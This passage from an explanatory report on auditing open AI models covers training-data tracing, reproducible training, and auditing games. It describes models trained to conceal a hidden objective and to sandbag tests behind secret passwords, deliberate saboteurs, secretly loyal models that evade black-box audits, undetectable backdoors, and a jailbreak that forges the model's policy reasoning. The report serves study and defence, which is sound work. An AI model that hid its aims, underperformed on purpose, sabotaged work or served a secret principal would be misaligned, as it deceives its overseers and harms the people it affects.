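Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not mean the document caused the answer. OLMoTrace also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in pieces of code made OLMoTrace lose track of the source for passages longer than about 15 tokens, because each new name broke the exact match. A more basic problem for checking alignment is that OLMoTrace starts from text the model has written, and a model with a hidden objective may write nothing suspicious during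 testing.

### What outsiders have found

Other researchers have gone further than matching words. Xiao and Aranguri (2026, *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*) studied OLMo 2's preference training, the stage in which a developer shows the model pairs of answers and trains it towards the better one. They found that this stage had taught the model to comply with some harmful requests when the prompt also contained a distraction. This was an unintended side effect of Ai2's ordinary training.

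To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri compared the model's internal numbers for the two answers in each training pair. They made a similar comparison for prompts that triggered the bad behaviour, then looked for training pairs whose difference pointed the same way. They then changed the training data and repeated that stage of training to see whether the behaviour changed. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports in its account of the same case, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, that removing the flagged pairs and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour.

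This case went through all five steps of scrutiny, which weights alone would not have allowed. With the weights, an outsider could have shown that the model sometimes complied, but tracing the fault to its source and testing a repair required the training pairs, the code, and the model from before preference training. The reporting step also worked, as Ai2 publicised the finding in September 2026. However, the model was small, and the people who examined it were specialists, of whom there are few.

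The same openness let Rosser and Lee show the method's limits in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3 and picked out several unwanted behaviours. They then scored the training documents for their part in each behaviour, using four kinds of method, one of which was to have another AI model read every document. Finally, they removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model. For broad behaviours, this often worked less well than removing documents at random. The exception was refusal. The OLMo 2 case was also about refusal, so its success may not carry over to subtler faults.

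Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes another approach, influence functions, which estimate how much a single training document shaped a given answer. Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty used them to look for the sources of a model's social reasoning. Liu and colleagues think such methods need too much computation to use on trillions of tokens. This is partly why small models matter. In November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five fully open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* recommends them for research on modest hardware into how models learn.

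### Is a weights file like source code?

The Swiss AI Initiative advertises its Apertus project with the line "Apertus is to AI as Open is to Source" and calls the project's data, code, weights and methods "documented and reproducible". In October 2026, four computer scientists at ETH Zurich, one of the universities behind Apertus, disputed that kind of comparison. They are not hostile to the project, and one of them, Florian Tramèr, is listed as an adviser in the first Apertus report, by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025).

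A compiler translates the source code a programmer writes into the program that the computer runs. A weights file is like the compiled program, because an automatic process produced it and it runs, but nobody can read it. The training data and code are like the source. But weights resemble source code in one respect, because people usually change a model by fine-tuning its weights, just as they change a program by editing its source. The comparison in the July letter from Microsoft, Meta and others therefore works better for altering models than for checking them.

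OLMo and Apertus publish their training data and code as well as their weights, but Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that the comparison with software still fails. They give four reasons: outsiders cannot reproduce the training, models are hard to patch, the harm from a flaw often falls on people other than the user, and neither weights nor data can be interpreted the way code can.

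In software, a reproducible build would expose a single extra instruction. The equivalent for a model is to repeat the training, which costs far more than most outsiders can pay and would still produce a different file from the one released.

The mismatch comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and the second 0.4 is lost in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The chips that train models split each sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. These tiny differences build up over the run. Repeating the training therefore fails to match the published weights even if the developer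 was honest, so a mismatch does not show that the developer secretly added something.

### A model that outsiders can replay

Gensyn, a company that works on distributed AI training, has shown that the mismatch between chips can be avoided, though with a trade-off. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights, adding the numbers in every sum in a fixed order so that different makes of chip give identical results. They published a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the model's state at each step. An auditor can load a checkpoint, repeat the steps that follow and compare fingerprints. If the developer had added undeclared data, the fingerprints would differ.

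Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers share the work of repeating the training run. At the speeds they report, one of the data-centre chips they used would need about a day for the 100 steps between two checkpoints and nearly two and a half years for all 400 billion tokens. Their proposal is an unusually exact form of the many-eyes argument, but it needs organisation. If 850 volunteers each picked one of the roughly 850 stretches between checkpoints at random, they would leave about 37 per cent of them unchecked.

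Training with this method was about five times slower than with ordinary software. Partly for that reason, the model saw a tenth as much text as a comparable OLMo model and did worse on standard tests. Training a model the size of OLMo 2 32B on as much data would take more than 200 times as much work. The published replay covers only the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text, and not the later training that shapes its conduct. Auditors also depend on Gensyn's proprietary library of mathematical operations. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that the method works for models of about a billion weights but not yet for the most capable ones.

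A perfect replay would prove only that the developer followed the declared recipe. Somebody would still have to examine the ingredients.

### How long would it take to read the data?

The training data for OLMo 2 32B comes to 4.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 3.5 trillion words at the English average of about three-quarters of a word per token. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 79,000 years to read it. The 15 trillion tokens of the first Apertus would take more than three times as long. By contrast, someone reviewing 200 lines of code an hour could read the half a million lines of OpenSSL in less than a year and a half of working time.

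Sampling does not help much in finding a rare fault. Suppose that 100 of the 3.2 billion documents are harmful and a team reads a million of them at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one harmful document is about 3 per cent, and the team would still have to recognise it. Zingg and colleagues point to research in which a few poisoned examples, some of them well disguised, were enough to plant a backdoor.

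Programs such as OLMoTrace can search the whole training set in seconds, but only for something the searcher can describe. The fourth difference, low interpretability, matters most here. A few lines of code completely explained the Heartbleed leak, but no training document or group of weights explains a model's behaviour in that way. Zingg and colleagues add that low interpretability also hampers attackers, who cannot be sure in advance what a poisoned document will do.

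### Repairing a released model

A model has no faulty line of code to correct, so to stop a behaviour developers can fine-tune the model or try unlearning, which covers methods meant to remove particular knowledge or habits from a finished model. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that both are unreliable and sometimes teach the model to hide the fault better. They see retraining from scratch as the only certain remedy, but it is too expensive to do every time someone finds a problem. Even a model trained on clean data can produce harmful text that did not appear in the data.

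Research on OLMo supports part of the many-eyes argument. Ai2 describes how Aravind Krishnan, Siva Reddy and Marius Mosbach used an OLMo model and its training data, Dolma, to study unlearning. They counted how often facts appeared in the data and found that frequent facts were harder to remove. They could not have done this count if the developer had kept the data private.

Distributing a repair is also difficult, because old copies stay in circulation and the repair may not fit a copy that someone has since fine-tuned. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run open models, lists the lack of an "undo button" among the models' drawbacks. The Apertus team partly addresses this by requiring people to accept a usage policy before they download the model, after which the team can reach them with updates. But the licence lets those people pass copies on, and the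 team has no such way to reach whoever receives them.

Supporters of open source recognised a similar limit long ago. *Increased security through open source* (2008) argues that publishing code improves security on general-purpose computers. It leaves out devices whose software people cannot easily patch, because different considerations may apply to them. Released models are more like those devices than like Linux.

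The remaining difference is who a flaw harms. A website that ignored Heartbleed put its own keys and customers at risk, so it had a reason to install the fix. If a model can be prompted to help someone make a weapon, the victims are strangers. The person misusing the model doesn't want to install a fix, and other users' updates don't protect the victims.

That argument is strong for misuse but weaker for hidden aims. If a model secretly worked against the company running it, the company would want the repair as much as any website's owner did. But the people a model affects are not always the ones running it. A benefits office might not be harmed by a model that treated some claimants unfairly, and the claimants could not install a new version.

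### What users must still take on trust

Zingg and colleagues compare closed models, fully open models and open-source programs in a table, which this shorter version follows.

| | Closed model | Fully open model | Open-source program |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users take on trust | How the developer trained the model, whether the service runs the advertised version, and whether updates change it | That the published data and code produced these weights, that the data hides no backdoor, and the makers of any closed model used along the way | Little in principle. In practice, the build tools, the other software it relies on, and the care of its reviewers |
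| What outsiders can check | Answers to test questions, benchmark scores, signs that the developer has swapped the model | All of that, plus the data, the code, the model's internals, and approximate reruns of parts of the training | The code, by reading and testing it, and the finished program, by rebuilding it |
| What a dishonest developer must do | Pass tests and avoid making users suspicious | Also hide the fault in material that anyone can inspect | Make harmful code look harmless to reviewers and scanning tools |

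A model released as weights alone falls between the first two columns, because its users can examine it but have to trust everything its developer says about how it was trained.

The middle column mentions closed models because developers of open models often use other models to write or grade training examples. For Apertus, an AI judge scored sample answers partly against the charter. A model can pick up traits from another model by training on its output, so an outsider may have every document in the training set and still not know why some of them were written as they were.

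Zingg and colleagues consider attested training a promising way to reduce the trust required. The developer runs the training inside a protected part of the chip, and the chip signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights. Users would then rely on the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. So far, researchers have shown this only for small models and for fine-tuning. Full openness would still be necessary, because users could not compare the record with data and code they had not seen.

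Zingg and colleagues conclude that openness does not remove the need to trust the developer, and that it also helps attackers. Someone who can search the training data can see which languages the model knows least well, and the model is more likely to comply with harmful requests in those languages. Some people reply that openness keeps developers honest because they could be exposed, but Zingg and colleagues doubt that this deters anyone while the chance of detection is low.

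Full openness is worth having even if it doesn't remove the need for trust. Outsiders can search the training data for benchmark questions to check whether a high score reflects ability or memory. They can review the code that selects and orders the data like any other program, and Zingg and colleagues agree that the many-eyes argument applies there. They can also rerun a stage of training with one thing changed. Outsiders traced the fault in OLMo 2 this way, which they could not have done with API access alone. These checks are good at catching a careful developer's mistakes. A developer who set out to deceive, as whoever planted the xz backdoor did, would have to work harder than with a closed model, but could probably still succeed.

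### How the EU's AI Act treats open models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, rewards a much weaker kind of openness. Article 53 gives developers of general-purpose models four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Article 53(2) lifts the first two for models under a free and open-source licence if the developers publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. Recital 102, in the Act's preamble, treats such models as highly transparent. The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, so many of the largest open models probably do not qualify.

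The two remaining duties apply to every developer because, as Recital 104 explains, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer respected copyright. But the summary of the training data is a general description, written largely for copyright holders and others with a legal interest in the data. It might name the main collections of text, but it would not help anyone find a hundred poisoned documents. The technical documentation, which open developers may skip, has to describe how they trained the model and chose the data, and this is closer to what an auditor needs. Zingg and colleagues note that lighter duties could leave open models with less scrutiny.

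The exemption also gives developers no reason to publish data and code, because they can qualify by releasing the weights under a suitable licence with the basic information. Publishing the data creates a legal risk, since anyone can search it for their own writing and sue. Zingg and colleagues report that this risk has already led developers to publish less data.

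## Two tests of outside auditors: a hidden objective and the gpt-oss contest

Outsiders can use the data and code of a fully open model to trace a fault they have already noticed. A hidden objective is harder to check for, because an audit that finds nothing could mean either that the model is clean or that the auditors missed something. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by planting an objective and seeing whether other people find it. Anthropic did this in early 2025 with one of its own models and four teams of specialists. That August, OpenAI offered the public $500,000 in prizes for finding faults in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model it had just released.

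### How Anthropic hid an objective

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues describe Anthropic's test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). The hidden objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during the later stages of training. Reward models have blind spots, and a language model can learn to exploit them instead of giving good answers.

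The researchers invented 52 such blind spots. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. They trained the model on fictional documents that presented these preferences as fact. Next they trained it to act on some of the blind spots, and it also acted on the others, which it had seen only in the documents. This suggests that it had picked up a general aim, to produce whatever it believed reward models would score highly, rather than a set of separate habits. Finally, the researchers trained it not to admit the aim when asked.

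Unwanted chocolate is harmless, but the arrangement is the one that worries people about real models.

### Four teams and three days

Marks and colleagues gave the model to four teams, which had up to three days to report what was wrong with it and why. The teams did not know the objective or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams received the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had only API access and did not find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives the same score of three out of four.

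The winning teams tried to provoke the model into revealing answers, searched its training data, and examined its internal states with sparse autoencoders. While a model processes a word, its state is a list of thousands of numbers, none of which means much alone. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, or features, and rewrites each state as a sum of just a few features that people can label.

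Suppose the state consists of just three numbers, 2, 5 and 3. If the dictionary has a cooking feature (1, 1, 0) and a feature for pleasing a judge (0, 1, 1), then twice the first plus three times the second gives (2, 5, 3). An auditor who couldn't interpret the three numbers now knows that the model is handling a recipe and, strangely, something about a judge.

Researchers usually name an autoencoder's features by collecting the passages of text that activate each one most strongly and seeing what they have in common. An auditor who saw an odd answer could trace it to the planted objective by looking up which features were active at that moment, then searching for the training text that activated them most strongly. That text included the fictional documents about what reward models rate highly.

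Searching the training data was more direct. Unlike users of OLMoTrace, who need exact wording, the teams could search by meaning. Once a team suspected that the model was trying to please its scorers, a search on that subject would turn up documents that plainly described the scorers' blind spots.

### What came from the weights and what came from the data

The game is evidence for giving auditors more than API access. It does not show whether weights alone would have been enough, because the winning teams had both weights and data and the losing team had neither.

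Someone with the access that an ordinary open-weight release gives could have repeated only part of the winners' work. They could have questioned the model without limits and either trained a sparse autoencoder for it, at some expense, or used a published one if one existed. But they would have had to label the autoencoder's features using public text, which does not contain the fictional documents. They might have found a feature related to scoring or approval, which would have been a good clue, though they could not have read the documents that explained it.

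Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents, which solved it 13 per cent of the time working alone and 42 per cent when they pooled their findings. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to solving the puzzle. This again supports giving auditors the training data as well as the weights, but most of the strongest open models are released without it.

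In a follow-up, Marks and colleagues, who already knew the hidden objective, compared eight auditing techniques. One was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation instead of the assistant's. They suspected that a model trained to conceal its objective as the assistant might reveal it in another role. This technique requires control over the text that the model continues, but no access to its training data or internals.

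### How far the result carries

The teams were skilled and knew there was something to find. Someone auditing a real model does not know this and has to decide when to stop looking. The researchers had also deliberately put the objective into the model through documents that described it, whereas an aim that emerged by accident in ordinary training might have no such documents behind it. Anthropic concedes that planted behaviours may not resemble those of real models.

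All the teams examined the same model, which did have a hidden objective, so the game did not test for false alarms. Three successes are also a small sample. If a team with full access had only a 37 per cent chance of succeeding, three such teams would still all succeed about one time in twenty. The same people cannot play again because they know the answer, and Anthropic considers it close to impossible to recruit enough experts for reliable statistics. According to its *Alignment Science Blog*, the company has since released an open-source replication of the test model, so other groups can at least try their own methods on a similar one.

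### The argument over access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues had already argued that auditors who can only send a model questions miss what stronger attacks, interpretability and fine-tuning could reveal. They also wanted auditors to see the data, code and documents behind a model, which they treated as a separate kind of access. The Anthropic game fits both arguments.

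*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) took a less demanding position, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than stronger access and, according to the paper, gives results guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee holds only if the model behaves the same way in an audit as it does in use, and a model with a backdoor or a hidden aim may not. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined this weakness.

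### A game that the auditors lost

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's game. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. A model that sandbagged on a test of dangerous skills might reach the public with too few safeguards.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed. A blue team of about the same size had to identify which ones did, and on which tests. The red team made the two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, by training Llama 3.3 70B, one of Meta's open-weight models, to copy the answers of a much weaker model from the same family. Each performed at full ability only when the input contained a secret password. Asked to count the musical instruments in a list that also included furniture, Cedar gave the correct answer of 11 with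 the password and 8 without it. Cedar's password was a string of rarely used symbols. Oak's was a two-space indent, instead of the usual four, in the text describing its tools.

The other three models were innocent, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to attract suspicion. Baobab used too many double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. The third, Yew, was a copy of the weak model with extra layers that did nothing, added to make it look like a larger model.

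In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internals, but could not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly. It rated all three innocent models as more than 90 per cent likely to be sandbagging and said it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It put Yew at 95 per cent, though Yew was in effect the same weak model the team already had as a trusted reference. The team expected a large model to do better, and read ordinary mistakes as deliberate ones.

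The white-box method did better than the prompts, but the blue team did not trust the result. The method was a probe, a simple formula that scores a model's internal numbers for signs of deception. To build it, the team told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, recorded the internal numbers, and found the weighted sum that best separated the two. Cedar scored high more consistently across many tests than any other model. However, double negatives also set off the probes, as the red team had expected, and the blue team couldn't correct for this or be sure what the probes were measuring.

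In the second phase the team had another 80 person-hours and was allowed to train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single correct answer to a test question. Cedar improved sharply across the tests, and the team now put the probability that it was sandbagging at 96 per cent. But the team judged only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. It never tried the method on Yew, or on the hacking exercises where Oak was holding back. A later trial showed that the method would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 percentage points. Models that were not sandbagging also sometimes improved, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging.

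One correct example brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers, even though the team struggled to tell which models were sandbagging. This is encouraging for people who hold the weights, since they can make a model do its best without first finding out whether it is hiding anything. But the method only works when somebody can supply a correct answer, as with a test question, and nobody knows what the right demonstration would be for a hidden aim.

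The game was harder on the auditors than Anthropic's because the red team was actively trying to fool them. In an earlier trial round with simpler models, the blue team did much better. It caught one of the two sandbaggers, somewhat suspected the other and made no false accusations. The final round was lenient in that the red team could not train its models specifically to defeat white-box methods, as a dishonest developer could. Taylor and colleagues stress that one blue team and ten models are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

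Sabotage is much easier to catch when a model does not hide it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide it. Sam Bowman, who helps audit Anthropic's models before release, received these and two versions not trained to sabotage, without knowing which was which. He sorted all five correctly within two hours, using about 2,100 test conversations that an automated auditor had run with each model.

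The automated auditor's summary had flagged only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual conversations, some of which included plain statements of intent, but it was lost when the program averaged over thousands of them. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. The model's internals contributed nothing to this audit, which depended on a person with the time and experience to read the conversations.

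### Asking the model or looking inside it

Anthropic's game could not separate the value of questioning a model from the value of looking inside it. Later experiments tried to do this by planting a secret in a model and giving an auditor one tool at a time.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use certain knowledge but deny having it. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another followed an encoded instruction in its input but would not decode it. The third answered as though it knew whether the user was a man or a woman, but denied knowing. A smaller AI model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret.

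The best methods were black-box. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue, or had it complete the user's side of the conversation. With these methods, the auditor guessed the encoded instruction and the user's gender correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. White-box methods also helped in these two cases, though less. No method did well on the secret word when the researchers asked the model for it outright. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case its internal numbers contain no trace of it.

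The way researchers build test models can distort results like these. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models on little except their secrets. This skewed the models' internal numbers towards the secret and made white-box methods look unrealistically good at finding the word. When they mixed in ten times as much ordinary conversation, the white-box methods' advantage shrank.

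In *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, an AI auditor did better with black-box tools than with white-box ones, though white-box tools helped with some models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the value of white-box tools depends on the planted behaviour. They trained medical models to let a patient's sex, age or race distort their answers, for instance by choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Each of three white-box tools helped an AI auditor with black-box access find the racial bias, but one of them, which pushes the model's internal state towards honesty, lowered the auditor's score on the age bias. The success of black-box questioning alone closely tracked how often the model mentioned the bias while reasoning aloud.

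Wang and colleagues also found that the way researchers plant a behaviour affects what the tools can find. Careless training damages a model's general ability, and white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, worked less well on some damaged models. Poor test models may therefore make these methods look worse than they are, as well as better. The pattern varied between biases, and the evidence is correlational. Even so, a ranking of tools from one set of planted behaviours may not hold for another, let alone for an aim that nobody planted.

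The evidence so far therefore gives weaker support than one might expect to the idea that auditors expose a model by looking inside it. Weights still add a good deal to API access, because a company's API may not allow every black-box method. A company can refuse to let customers write the start of the model's answer, or limit how many questions they send. Someone with the weights faces neither restriction, and can also fine-tune the model, the approach that came closest to working for the blue team. If the developer has published an earlier version, an auditor can compare the two to see what the later training changed. Cywiński and colleagues note that outside auditors of unreleased models generally have only black-box access.

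### The gpt-oss contest

OpenAI's contest gave these advantages to everyone at once. According to Infosecurity Magazine, gpt-oss-20b can run on most desktops and laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory, so hardware was not the obstacle it is with the largest open models. The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, from 5 August 2025, the day of the model's release, to 26 August.

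*Red-Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), the contest's official description, asked for previously unreported harmful behaviour and listed nine themes. Five are close to a hidden objective: deception, hidden motives behind apparent obedience, sabotage, sandbagging, and behaving differently under test. The other four were reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task properly), unsafe use of tools, leaking data, and problems with the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers.

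Each team could submit up to five findings, with the prompts and outputs needed to repeat them. Teams could use black-box or white-box methods but could not retrain the model or change its weights, so the contest excluded the technique that would prove most useful in the British game. Teams also did not have the training data, which OpenAI had not released.

The judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, how many people it could affect, how new it was, how easily others could repeat it, and how much others could learn from the method. Ten winners were to receive $50,000 each, equal to 25 years of donations to OpenSSL at the rate before Heartbleed. The seven judges included Marks, who had worked on Anthropic's game, and Joseph Bloom, who worked on the British one.

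These rules attracted a great deal of attention, but they rewarded teams only for finding faults. A team that spent three weeks looking for hidden motives and found none had nothing to submit. Someone who wants to know whether an alignment claim is true would value a careful negative result, with a record of what the team tried. Weedon (2025), writing two days after the launch in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, also noted the emphasis on "novel" vulnerabilities.

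Sources differ on how many people took part. A copy of the contest page, probably from before the deadline, lists 5,555 entrants and 207 submissions. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from a German research centre, reports more than 5,900 participants and more than 600 teams. By either count, most people who signed up did not submit anything.

### What the entrants found

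The best-described finding came from a project by Charles Ye and a partner. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, Durner, a contestant who attended the closing workshop, called the project his favourite. The model reasons about OpenAI's rules before it answers, and Ye's team wrote fake reasoning of that kind into the user's message. One forged passage claimed that users with a lucky coin may receive restricted information, and the model went along with it.

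The team then used the weights to find out why. They trained a classifier on the model's internal numbers to tell which part of a conversation a piece of text belonged to, and it classified the forged passage as the model's own reasoning about policy. The trick also worked on o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models. This is good evidence for one part of the many-eyes argument, that outsiders can learn something about a closed model by studying a fault in an open one. But the fault is a failure to obey rules, not a sign that the model has an aim of its own.

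Other entries were similar. Shuo Chen's team, which placed in the top 20, worked on ways around safety measures that rely on the model's reasoning. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025) reports that the model can get stuck in loops of repetition and behaves unpredictably when a request mixes things its rules allow with things they forbid. The model will also accept a harmful request that follows the outline of its own reasoning about a safe one. The paper found the model strongly robust to ordinary harmful requests, however.

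Some entries used terms associated with hidden aims to describe simpler behavior. *Deception and emergent harm*, one entrant's own report, lists deception among its confirmed vulnerabilities, but it describes a model willing to take part in deception when prompted. Such a model is obeying the user, perhaps too readily, whereas a model with a hidden objective would lie for its own purposes.

Durner studied signs that the model gives different answers when it seems to recognise a test. According to Durner's *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the jury gave him an honourable mention and called this "particularly interesting work in evaluation-aware sandbagging". Such inconsistency could come from a hidden motive or from a quirk of phrasing, so it is a reason to look further.

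### What became of the findings

There is little public information from here on, and most of it comes from winners and other contestants, some of whom had something to gain. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, announced in a press release that it was among the ten winners and that its findings show the need to govern whole systems built on AI models. In their accounts, the participants do not say how many findings the judges reproduced, or whether the findings led OpenAI to change gpt-oss-20b or train a later model differently.

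The findings did at least become public in some form. The rules kept each team's files private only until the deadline, and the organisers held an online workshop in October. Durner writes that fifteen teams presented, from among the winners and honourable mentions. The contest's stated purpose was to help shape better alignment tools and safety benchmarks. It may have done so without being credited. Any repair to the model would not have reached copies people had already downloaded.

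Judging was also a bottleneck. The official timetable gave the seven judges 16 days to review more than 600 submissions of up to five findings each. That meant as many as 3,000 findings, or over 400 per judge unless they had help. Careful checking takes longer than that. Durner later found that one chart in his own entry had used the wrong baseline, which had reversed the direction of a result, and he published a correction in *Kaggle OpenAI gpt-oss red teaming challenge*. He also published his prompts, code and data, so other people could check the new version.

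### A few experts and a paid crowd

| | Anthropic's auditing game | OpenAI's gpt-oss contest |
|---|---|---|
| Who looked | Four teams of specialists | More than 600 teams that chose to enter |
| What they knew | The model had something to hide | Nine kinds of fault to look for, any of which might be absent |
| Access | Weights and training data for three teams, an API for the fourth | Weights for everyone, but no training data and no retraining |
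| Time | Up to three days | Three weeks |
| Who could judge the result | Organisers who knew the answer | Judges who could rate what teams found but not what they missed |
| Result | Three teams found the objective | Many weaknesses, and no hidden objective in the published accounts |

The contest shows that prize money can get enough people to examine a model small enough to run at home. It is much weaker evidence about whether they can detect a hidden objective, since nobody knows whether gpt-oss-20b had one.

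Raymond's arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much can be inferred from the lack of a reported hidden objective. If 600 teams had each searched independently for one, with the same chance of finding it, each would have needed a chance of about one in 200 for it to be 95 per cent likely that at least one team succeeded. But the contest had nine themes, and if only one team in nine looked for hidden motives, each would have needed a chance of about one in 23. Any overlap between the teams' methods would raise the requirement further. In the British game, a skilled team with 160 person-hours did worse than chance on five models.

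The two designs could be combined. Software testers sometimes plant known bugs in a program to measure how thoroughly they search it. If they find six of ten planted bugs and 30 others, they have probably caught about 60 per cent of the real bugs, which leaves about 20. A contest organiser could likewise include a few models with planted objectives without saying which. The estimated share of problems found would be too high if planted objectives are easier to find than natural ones, as they may well be. But it would give the public some idea of how much to trust a crowd that reports nothing, which OpenAI's contest could not do.

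## Planted backdoors in open-weight models

In the auditing games that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute ran, the people who planted the fault wanted a fair contest. A developer that wanted a released model to serve it secretly would not want one, nor would a ruler with power over the developer. Either could spend months hiding the behaviour, test the model against every published detection method before release, and then cite the open weights as proof of good faith. Outsiders would have a reasonable chance of finding a crude backdoor triggered by one fixed phrase. They seem much less likely to detect a model that quietly favours somebody whenever an opportunity arises.

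### Secret loyalties

The concern reached a wide audience in April 2025, when Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups* with the research group Forethought. Anyone seizing power has so far needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. Davidson and his co-authors argued that AI systems could do much of the work of these people, and that systems with a hidden loyalty to one leader would help a small group seize power. They recommended that AI projects audit their models for such loyalties and guard against tampering, and that governments set rules for state and military use of AI.

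*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without operators, auditors or users knowing. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies such models by how broad a range of circumstances activates the loyalty, from a fixed trigger to the model's own ongoing judgement of the situation, and by how broad a range of actions the model takes, from one prepared act to whatever it thinks useful. An ordinary backdoor is narrow on both scales. A model that is broad on both might bias a ministry's budget advice one day and leave a security hole in a program the next, with no phrase common to the two conversations.

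### A loyalty that testers missed

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built test models with the narrower kind of loyalty and measured how well auditors could find it. They used Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in sizes of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. When a user expressed extreme views that would help one particular politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. It did so in about 70 per cent of test conversations where the views favoured that politician, and in at most 1 per cent where they favoured a different one. On everyday requests it answered almost exactly as the original Qwen model did.

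Lamerton and Roger then tried five black-box methods, such as asking the model outright, writing the start of its answer, and letting it write the user's side of the conversation. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what kind of conversation triggered it. Some methods worked once the auditors knew the politician's name, but none succeeded in more than 17 per cent of attempts.

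Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones until it was given both the politician and the condition. The loyal behaviour then appeared in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations. But the smallest model had produced loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of such conversations before any loyalty training, so auditors who strongly suspect a loyalty could also wrongly flag a model that has none.

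A planted loyalty must have a beneficiary, which Kwon and colleagues think gives defenders a place to start. Suppose auditors list 500 people and institutions that a model might serve, and 100 circumstances in which it might do so. Testing each of the 50,000 combinations with 20 conversations would take a million conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider brute-force searches of this kind too expensive, but a thousand volunteers with the weights could each run a thousand conversations. They would have to divide up the list, and the right combination would have to be on it.

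Some people have started looking for planted backdoors. *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI*, a participant's account, describes a weekend hackathon on secret loyalties that Apart Research organised in July 2026. Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods and invite others to try white-box methods on their models.

### What the 2022 theorem proves

In theory, someone planting a backdoor could do much better than Lamerton and Roger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines "undetectable" through a guessing game. A judge receives a model that is equally likely to be clean or backdoored and has to say which it is. The backdoor is undetectable if no judge with a feasible amount of computing time can do noticeably better than a coin toss. Formally, as the length n of the backdoor's secret key grows, the judge's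 advantage over chance must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every higher power of n.

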